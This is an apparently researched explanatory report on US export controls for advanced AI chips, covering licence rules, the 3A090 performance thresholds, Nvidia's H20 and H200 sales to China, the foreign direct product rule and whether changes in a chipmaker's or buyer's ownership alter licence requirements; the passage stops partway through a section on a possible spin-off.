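# Export controls on advanced chips: whether sales can continue under new owners, and whether the controls slow Chinese AI

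## Advanced chips and the law that restricts their sale

Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US government to ship the most advanced American AI chips to Chinese buyers, and the government still refuses licences for the fastest chips by default. These restrictions, known as export controls, also cover chips made in Taiwan, buyers in Europe whose parent company is in Beijing and, since November 2026, large amounts of computing power that a Chinese company rents in someone else's data centre.

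These rules raise a practical question for companies about whether a sale that needs a licence today will still need one after the chipmaker or the customer changes owners. They also raise the policy question of whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built to carry out a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. A laptop's main processor handles more varied work but does far fewer calculations at once. The parallel design comes from video games, where a computer must calculate the colour of millions of points on a screen many times a second. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the turn to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used graphics chips from Nvidia, a Californian company, to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph.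 Nvidia then redirected its investment towards AI.

Large AI models need many of these chips because training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. A language model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model is fed text in small pieces, called tokens, and its parameters are corrected after each batch. As a rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still commonly used for comparison, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, training the model would take nearly 2,900 years on one H100, or about 65 days on 16,000 of them working together without interruption.

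Running the finished model takes much less arithmetic per token than training it, but each user's request requires new computation. Memory is also a limit. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes up 800 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80, so storing it takes ten chips. The chips also have to read those parameters from memory repeatedly, which is why AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed beside the processor.

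A company builds up compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run models, thousands of chips at a time. A control on chips limits compute only if it limits the total number of chips a company can get. A few hundred chips that get past the control make little difference to a project that needs sixteen thousand.

### From a Californian design to a data centre

The H200 is a later Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100. Nvidia designs it in the United States but has no factory to make it, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which forms the circuits, some 80 billion transistors per chip, on discs of silicon in Taiwan. The high-bandwidth memory comes largely from South Korea, where SK Hynix is the leading producer. TSMC or a specialist contractor then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base, a step called advanced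 packaging. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, typically put eight of the finished modules in one machine along with ordinary processors and networking gear. The machine goes to the owner of a data centre, who may use it or rent it out.

Few companies can do any of these steps. ABC News, drawing on S&P Global Market Intelligence, reports that manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory have all struggled to keep up with demand. With supply this short, selling a chip to China often means that an American customer has to wait for one, and the licence conditions reflect that concern.

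On this path the finished H200 does not have to enter the United States, but US law still applies to it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an item outside the country is subject to US rules if it is of US origin, contains more than a small share of controlled US content, or is the direct product of certain US technology or software. The last condition, known as the foreign direct product rule, matters most for chips from Taiwan.

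### The agency, the statute and the licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the wider system of statutes that restrict exports of weapons and "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. AI chips are dual-use, and BIS's authority over them comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which the President signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill.

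The Act, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, directs the President to control items under US jurisdiction when they are exported from the United States, reexported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The government is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy, and only as far as necessary to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential or to further US foreign policy. Congress also cautioned in the Act that controls are generally less effective when one country applies them alone to goods widely available elsewhere. How far that caution applies to AI chips depends on how good China's own chips are.

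The Act lets BIS change its rules without first inviting public comment, and BIS uses that freedom. Its chip rules of January and November 2026 both took effect on the day of publication. Nor does BIS always hold the pen. In announcing the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order of 2026.)

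The rules are set out in the Export Administration Regulations. Under the *General Prohibitions* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a sale needs no licence unless the regulations expressly require one. If they do, and no standing exception covers the sale, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other agencies.

A sale that needs a licence may still be allowed, depending on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set for that kind of sale. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse the licence unless the applicant can show why the sale should be an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without a presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, the licence is closer to a formality. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips going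 to Macau, or to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). It set a presumption of approval for other destinations where a licence was necessary, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

The middle policy arrived for China in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips to users in China moved from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify a good deal in return:

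- American customers will face no delay, and the exports will not take up factory capacity needed for chips for US users.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The recipient will screen its own users to keep out unauthorised ones.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will have tested the chips before they leave.

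The easier policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to travel to America for testing before it can go to China. The presumption of denial still applies to chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China and to those sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. A firm in Shanghai can therefore have its application judged on the merits, while its Frankfurt branch would face a presumption of denial for the same chip.

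### Four questions about a sale

Whether a sale needs a licence nearly always depends on the four facts listed in *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A fifth, conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, rarely affects whether an ordinary chip sale needs one. Individual controls combine the four facts differently. Some apply to one type of chip in a list of countries, others to one type of use anywhere in the world.

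The exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where criteria such as total processing performance, a regulatory measure of speed, determine whether a chip counts as advanced. The destination is the country where the item will end up, regardless of any stops on the way. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that need a licence for advanced chips because it judged the risk of diversion there to be too high. Diversion means delivery to someone other than the declared user.

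Whether a chip sale needs a licence can depend on how the chips will be used, even when the chip and the building stay the same. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. This requirement does not apply if the chips run commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users.

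Ownership matters for the remaining question, who receives the item. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extends each listing to companies that listed parties own by half or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended the rule within weeks, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Advanced chips are also subject to a headquarters test, which treats a company as Chinese, whether or not it is listed, if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Doubts about this test arose when BIS dropped a later rule that had restated it. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), guidance of 31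 May 2026 resolved these doubts by confirming that the licence requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the subsidiary is located.

Ownership can also exempt a buyer from a control. The new licence requirement for Singapore and the other four countries does not apply to chips destined for companies with an American ultimate parent, if the exporter files certain reports. When a control on use depends on a parent company's nationality, as the rule on data centres does, the relevant parent is still that of whoever receives the computing power.

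The ownership of a chip's designer can affect whether the law treats the chip as restricted. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a presumption that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if designers without approved status order them. The presumption binds chip factories and packaging firms, and since November 2026 the ways to rebut it have depended partly on where the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. But this is a rule of evidence for chips whose status is in doubt, and an H200 is restricted whoever owns Nvidia.

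### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first presented the controls as a military measure. Its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". A year later, BIS explained that advanced AI models trained on these chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. It also said China sought such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

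By November 2026 the most capable models had become the target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the new rule as a way to keep Chinese companies from using US chips to train advanced models, and listed cyber-espionage and disinformation as dangers alongside weapons. Morrison Foerster interpreted all the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit the compute Chinese companies can use to develop and deploy frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, for civilian as well as military purposes. Hindering weapons development and limiting frontier AI are different aims that require different evidence. A weaker Chinese chatbot would be evidence that the controls had limited frontier AI, but it wouldn't show whether any weapon had become harder to design. The easing of January 2026 doesn't fit either aim neatly. BIS justified it by the security benefits of American leadership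 in AI, and the terms President Trump announced the month before included paying the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first licence requirements on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In October 2023 it revised the definition of an advanced chip and introduced the headquarters test. It added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced, and in September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which is now suspended. In January 2026 it began to review licence applications for sales of H200-class chips to China case by case. In November 2026 it extended the controls to rented computing power and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

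### A new owner for the seller, a new owner for the buyer

The law treats two kinds of ownership change very differently, though discussions of getting round the controls often confuse them. In the first, the chipmaker is sold. If a foreign group bought Nvidia and moved its headquarters abroad, the H200 would have the same classification, destination and user as before. None of the four questions is about the seller, and the Act covers exports by foreign persons as well as American ones. Only a change in how the chip is made, and with whose technology, might take it outside American jurisdiction.

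A change in the customer's ownership can also change whether a sale needs a licence. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a licence to receive an H200. If the parent sells that subsidiary to a French group, the headquarters test no longer covers it, and it may not need a licence, provided that the sale is genuine, no listed party is involved and the computing power does not flow back to Chinese customers. Conversely, a German company that could buy the chip without a licence needs one once a company headquartered in Shenzhen acquires it.

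## Which chips need a licence

The customer's ownership matters only if the chip itself falls under the controls. US regulations define an advanced chip by a numerical test, which anyone can apply using the maker's datasheet and the chip's size. BIS rewrote the test in 2023, after Nvidia had released two chips that stayed within the earlier limits. When Nvidia designed another chip to stay within the new limits, the government restricted that chip by letter without changing the test.

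### How the regulations measure a chip

Advanced chips come under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the text of the entry, which uses two measures. One is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what an AI chip does. The industry counts each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The speed printed on the datasheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying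 by the bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

Exporters must use the highest TPP the chip reaches at any bit length. They may ignore the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

The other measure relates speed to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

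A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The die area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make.

The entry has two tiers for processors. A chip falls into the upper tier, 3A090.a, if it meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more

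It falls into the lower tier, 3A090.b, if it meets either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres fall outside both tiers unless their TPP reaches 4,800. An exporter may be able to use a licence exception for data-centre chips in the lower tier after notifying BIS. A third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

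Without the density measure, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining more small chips, each below the TPP limit. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of 6.7 on a die of 300 square millimetres, which puts it in the upper tier. On 400 square millimetres its density is 5.0, in the lower tier, and on 700 it is 2.9, in neither tier. A maker can therefore avoid the controls by putting modest performance on a large die, but this makes each unit of performance more expensive.

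Nvidia's published specifications give these results for four of its data-centre chips, in the versions with the fastest connections:

| Chip | Trillion operations a second at 16 bits | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
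| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4,000 | neither |

The A100, which dates from 2020, exceeds the TPP threshold of 4,800 by 4%. The H100 and H200 share a processor with more than three times the threshold TPP. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the lower tier, and its density is just under 3.2, the level at which it would have needed a licence under the other condition. Nvidia made the H20 from the same large die as the H100 but disabled much of its processing capacity. The disabled parts still count towards the area, so disabling them lowered the density as well as the TPP. A chip with the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have needed a licence.

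### The test of 2022 and the chips that met it

The US government first restricted these products in August 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security turned the restriction into a general rule on advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

Under that rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two thresholds: a processing performance score of 4,800, which is still used today, and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory. The A100's transfer rate was exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

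The second limit, on the link between chips, was aimed at large clusters. The thousands of chips that train a large model must exchange results at every step, and if the exchange is slow, the processors sit idle. The limit left Chinese companies free to buy fast chips for jobs that one chip can do by itself.

Nvidia responded with the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in early 2023. These were the A100 and H100 with the chip-to-chip link cut to 400 gigabytes a second. Their TPP stayed at 4,992 and 15,824, but the control applied only to chips that exceeded both the TPP and link-speed limits, so neither needed a licence.

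The H800's slower link reduced its performance less than the link speeds alone would imply. An H800 took two and a quarter times as long as an H100 to move the same data, but programmers can arrange the work so that a chip calculates while data is still on its way. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had done this when training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old paragraph in 3A090 with the present two tiers. Link speed was no longer a criterion, and the A800 and H800 fell into the upper tier, which ended sales that had been legal for about a year. The chips already in China stayed there. Because the link test was gone, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, could have the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second.

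### A slow processor with fast memory

A chip's usefulness depends on the work it does. Training is mostly arithmetic, which the H20 does slowly. The training run worked out earlier, which takes 16,000 H100s about 65 days, would take 16,000 H20s about 440 days at the same efficiency.

When a finished language model serves a single user, its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read memory. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to read the parameters again for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads that in 17.5 milliseconds, so it can give one user at most 57 tokens a second. An H100 has slower memory and needs 20.9 milliseconds, which limits it to 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes the H20 only about half a millisecond. The H20, which needed no licence, is therefore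 about a fifth faster for a single user than the H100, which needed one.

The H100 again outperforms the H20 when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the parameters once for a whole batch of users but must do more arithmetic for each user. In this example, processor speed becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. A service busy enough to fill batches of that size gets almost seven times as much output from an H100 as from an H20.

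In practice the gap is often narrower. The chip also has to store and read data about each user's conversation, and it cannot share that reading across a batch. Chips with fast memory therefore have an advantage in long conversations and with models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory bandwidth, and the two tiers for processors set no limit on it.

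### The H20 and the government's share

For about 17 months after the 2023 rule took effect, Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. In April 2025 the government told the company that it now needed one for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS imposed the requirement by letter, which it can do for a single company without changing 3A090, so the H20 still appears uncontrolled when checked against the published thresholds. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

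The government reversed its decision within three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and BIS began to issue them in August. Officials argued that China was getting only an inferior product and that its developers would stay dependent on American technology. In return for the licences, Nvidia and AMD, which had a similar chip for China, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

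The legal basis for that payment was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The government published no regulation to put the 15% into force. It also collected little, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that the administration would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20 and a fifth more memory bandwidth.

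The 25% fee took the form of an import duty. The export rule of January 2026 contains no fee. Instead, the duty is due when an H200 made in Taiwan enters the United States for the testing that the rule requires. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised its semiconductor tariffs at the same time as it eased the export policy, using the same performance thresholds for both. A duty on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form.

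### The conditions of January 2026

The January rule left the H200 in 3A090.a, so Nvidia still needs a licence for every sale to China. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, is only just within them, which suggests that BIS set the limits to include products it had already decided to allow. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so licence applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

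Memory bandwidth became part of a published test for processors three years after the first chip rule. Link speed is also back in the rules, but without a limit. The exporter has to report it to BIS, along with the chip's memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explain any change in the specifications since launch.

The cap on volume applies to each product separately. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's certification, the total TPP of a product that an exporter ships to China and Macau may not exceed half the total it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, the cap would be 500,000. The cap stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips, and it would be zero for a chip made only for China, since no American customer buys it.

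Other conditions cover what happens after delivery. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military users or weapons work, describe the physical security at the site, and name any remote users who are based, or have a parent company, in China or seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may share the weights (the learned numbers) of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

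These promises are hard to enforce inside a Chinese data centre. The American laboratory can confirm what chips do only before they are exported, and it tests only a sample from each batch. For everything else, BIS relies largely on what the buyer tells the exporter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the easier policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said in a BIS statement that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Officials had made the same argument for the H20, but the chip covered by the easier policy is also good at training.

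The November 2026 rule appears to have left the policy in place. Morrison Foerster's list of its changes includes new destinations, rented computing power and the duties of chip factories, but not the 3A090 thresholds or the review of H200 applications. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia has nevertheless stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200 and H20, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter.

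### What a fixed line can and cannot do

A numerical threshold is useful because the exporter and the government can both check it. They can establish that a chip with a TPP of 15,824 is above 4,800 without guessing at the customer's intentions. A company can tell at the design stage whether it will need a licence, and a laboratory can measure the finished product.

The rules can fail if a designer misstates the figures, because the factory that makes the chip may have no other source for them. BIS dealt with this in January 2025 by telling factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced processor belongs in 3A090.a. Under the 2025 text, they could overcome the presumption with figures from an approved designer, or by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). A factory can estimate the transistor count from the area of the die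 and the manufacturing process, without relying on the designer.

A fixed threshold also catches products that nobody meant to restrict, and it catches more of them as ordinary chips get faster. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 900 AI chip products, and CSET's *A Growing Yard* points out that BIS left general-purpose processors (CPUs) off its list of the chips it had in mind, yet a CPU that exceeded the thresholds would still need a licence. The problem has already affected gaming products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, has a TPP of about 5,300, and the company released a version for China, the 4090D, with about 4,700.

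The 4090D illustrates the more serious objection, that a manufacturer can work out from a published limit exactly what it may still sell. Nvidia set the A800's link at 400 gigabytes a second when the limit was 600, and the H20's TPP at 2,368 when the limit was 2,400. Both choices were lawful, and BIS had arguably invited them by publishing a number. Designing to the limit becomes a problem for the policy when the limit leaves out something that matters. The 2022 test did not cover chips with fast processors and slow links, and the 2023 test did not cover chips with slow processors and fast memory.

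BIS can redraw the thresholds, as their defenders point out, but it has done so slowly. The A800 and H800 stayed legal for about a year after the first rule, and the H20 for about 17 months after the second. A new limit doesn't affect chips already delivered, so each delay let Chinese companies build up a stock they could use for years. The letter of April 2025 was quicker than a new rule but lacked the clarity that makes thresholds attractive. It bound only the company that received it, and it left Nvidia with billions of dollars' worth of chips made to a specification that had been legal until then. BIS has also loosened the controls, opening a route to China in January 2026 for chips with more than four times the TPP at which the upper tier begins.

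The volume cap in the January rule addresses the design problem better than another threshold would. Because it ties exports to American sales of the same product, a manufacturer gains nothing by designing a special model for China in the range the rule covers. But the cap applies only to chips that need a licence under 3A090. Below a TPP of 2,400, a manufacturer with a large enough die can still pair a slow processor with very fast memory, and the published thresholds will not stop the sale.

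## Whether a chipmaker can sell freely after changing its owner or country

Nvidia lost billions of dollars when the US government stopped its H20 sales. A company in that position might wonder whether it could avoid US export controls by ceasing to be American. The argument is that the controls bind US companies, and a chipmaker that foreigners buy, or that moves its headquarters abroad, is no longer a US company and can therefore sell freely to China.

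Companies do change nationality, so the argument is mostly right on that point, but it is wrong about whom the controls bind. The controls on high-bandwidth memory apply whoever owns the factory. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean companies that make this memory in South Korea, yet since December 2024 they have needed a US licence to ship the most advanced kinds to China as separate parts.

A few controls depend on nationality. Since October 2022, "US persons" have needed permission to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and BIS refined this rule a year later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). But an American engineer at a foreign-owned chipmaker is still a US person, so selling the company to a foreign owner would not free much of its staff from this rule.

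### When an item is subject to the regulations

BIS has authority over an item only if it is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines that status without asking about the seller's nationality. An exporter can work through it in four questions:

1. Is the item in the United States? If so, it is subject to the regulations, even if it is only passing through on its way between two other countries.
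2. Is it of US origin? If so, it remains subject to the regulations anywhere in the world.
3. Is it foreign-made, with controlled US parts, software or technology inside? The answer then depends on the US share of its value, under the de minimis rule.
4. Did US technology, software or equipment go into making it? If so, the foreign direct product rule may apply.

A single yes can be enough to make an item subject to the regulations, but its sale may still not need a licence. An H200 on its way to a Dutch university, for example, is subject to the regulations but ordinarily needs no licence. Published information, including patents, is outside the regulations, so anyone in Shanghai may study Nvidia's patents. That exclusion doesn't cover Nvidia's unpublished design files.

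Many foreign products contain some American components, and BIS uses the de minimis rule to avoid controlling all of them. BIS divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the finished item. For most destinations, including China, this part of the rules does not cover the item if the result is 25% or less. The limit is 10% for Iran, Cuba and a few other countries under the tightest embargoes.

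Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a piece of networking equipment for $100,000, and $20,000 of that is controlled US parts. At 20%, the parts are too small a share to make the equipment subject to the regulations when it goes to China, but $30,000 of such parts would be enough. The exporter has to use fair market values and, under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, counts only the parts that would need a licence or a licence exception for the final destination. The same equipment can therefore be over the limit for China and have no controlled content for France.

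BIS has removed the de minimis allowance for the cases that concern it most. Any US content brings certain machines for printing circuits on silicon under the regulations if they will be used for the most advanced chips. Morrison Foerster explains that a supplier also cannot rely on the allowance under the November 2026 rule if it knows that covered US items inside a foreign product will serve a restricted type of data centre. The allowance matters little for AI chips, because the way a chip was made can subject it to the regulations even if it contains no American parts.

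### Foreign chips made with American technology

BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* describes two ways a foreign-made item can fall under US export controls. The item may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, as when a factory in Taiwan makes a chip from an American design. Or it may come from a plant that is a product of US technology, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all Californian companies, so a chip from its advanced factories can meet this second condition even if no American helped design it.

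The rule has several versions, which cover different products and are triggered by different destinations or customers. It became famous when BIS applied it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but a listing only affects items that are subject to the regulations, so Huawei could still buy chips from foreign factories. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips that those factories made from Huawei's own designs with US equipment. Huawei could still buy other companies' chips off the shelf, so on 17 August 2020 BIS widened the rule to any covered foreign product in a transaction to which a listed Huawei company was a party. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

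Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, continued to supply Huawei, selling it about 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion between August 2020 and September 2021. The drives fell under the rule even though Seagate made them abroad and its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2024) identifies the group's parent as an Irish public limited company. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, the company had wrongly assumed that only the last stage of manufacturing counted. BIS looked at the whole process and treated equipment involved in any stage of production as essential. That equipment included a laser system, a product of US technology, that inspected disks for pits and bumps.

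Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS (2023) estimated was more than twice its net profit from the sales. Bloomberg Law's *Seagate Reaches $175 Million Investor Settlement on Huawei Sales* (2026) reports that the company also settled with shareholders who said it had hidden the breach from them.

An Irish parent did not protect Seagate, but the case is weaker evidence about a company with no American operations. BIS charged subsidiaries in California and Singapore, and the Californian one had approved more than a billion dollars of credit for Huawei. The behaviour of other suppliers is stronger evidence. According to the order, STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, and SK Hynix asked the US government for a licence. These companies had foreign owners and factories, but they still gave up or suspended business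 with a large customer.

BIS wrote the version for AI chips in October 2022. It covers any chip in entry 3A090 that meets one of the two manufacturing conditions, computers that contain such chips, and the technology to develop or produce them. At first it applied only to certain destinations and buyers. In November 2024 it covered items bound for China and certain other countries, or for companies anywhere with a Chinese parent, so it did not cover a Taiwanese-made H100 shipped to an ordinary Dutch buyer.

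The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 ended that limit (Faegre Drinker, 2025) and extended the version for AI chips to every destination. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so companies were unsure how much of it still applied until the November 2026 rule repealed most of it but kept the worldwide scope. An H200 is now subject to the regulations from the time it leaves the factory in Taiwan, so a Dutch buyer who resells it to Shenzhen needs a licence, just as Nvidia would.

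### If Nvidia moved its headquarters

If Nvidia reincorporated in the Netherlands, moved its executives to Amsterdam and kept its shareholders, it would still need the same licence to sell the H200 to China. TSMC would still make the chip from the same design on the same machines, so the chip would still meet both manufacturing conditions. Any chips in American warehouses would be subject to the regulations because of their location alone.

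If Nvidia moved to the Netherlands and took its existing design files along, they would still be US-origin technology. Sending them there would be an export. It would not ordinarily need a licence if the recipient were a Dutch-owned company, but sending the files on to China would need one.

If the Dutch company's engineers later built new designs on the American files, those designs would mix foreign and US technology. The company would have to calculate whether the controlled US share exceeded 25% of the value, and it would have to file a report with BIS before relying on the 25% allowance. Even a design made from scratch could be a direct product of US software, since the leading design programs come from American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence. A design that used neither the American files nor American software would still be manufactured in a factory full of American machines.

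The move could even increase the restrictions on Nvidia. Its offices in Singapore currently qualify for the exemption from the November 2026 licence requirement because their ultimate parent is American. Under the terms Morrison Foerster describes, they would lose the exemption if the parent became Dutch, and Nvidia would need licences to send its newest chips to its own engineers there.

US investment review would probably not stop a chipmaker from moving abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government agencies, examines deals that give foreigners control of an American business. A company whose owners are still mostly Americans does not come under foreign control just by changing its address.

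Broadcom, another chipmaker, moved in the opposite direction, from Singapore to the United States. In March 2018, while it was still based in Singapore, President Trump blocked it from taking over Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips. Broadcom completed its move weeks later. An American headquarters makes it easier to buy American companies, but it does not affect whether a given chip may go to China.

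### If a foreign fund bought Nvidia

A takeover would first go to CFIUS. The buyer has to notify the committee in advance if the American company has technology that would need a licence to be exported to that buyer, and the committee can examine other takeovers on its own initiative. It has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. It can demand conditions, such as American directors or limits on access to technology, and it can refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it. In 2017 President Trump stopped a fund with Chinese state backing from buying Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company whose chips were much less sensitive than Nvidia's.

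Even if an Abu Dhabi fund won approval to buy Nvidia, the H200 would need the same licence for China as before. Sending Nvidia's design files to the fund's head office would also need a licence, despite the fund's ownership, because the United Arab Emirates is among the countries for which advanced chips and their technology require one. Nvidia's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia would lose the exemption for American-owned recipients, as they would if the company moved to Amsterdam.

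Nvidia would be worse off under a Chinese buyer than under any other. Under the headquarters test, even its offices in Germany or Israel would then need a licence to receive Nvidia's own products. The US has already restricted one European chipmaker, Nexperia, because of its Chinese parent, which is on the Entity List.

### If Nvidia spun off its China business

A spin-off looks more promising, because the new company would be Chinese and could claim to be selling at home. The idea was circulating in April 2025, two weeks after the government imposed the licence requirement on the H20. Global Times' *Nvidia denies claims it plans to spin off Chinese operations* (2025) quotes a post on X that its author labelled a rumour. It said Nvidia was considering a joint venture in China and might later spin off its operations there. The supposed aim was to keep Chinese developers using CUDA, the software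 programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. TechNode attributes a similar story to Digitimes, a Taiwanese trade publication.

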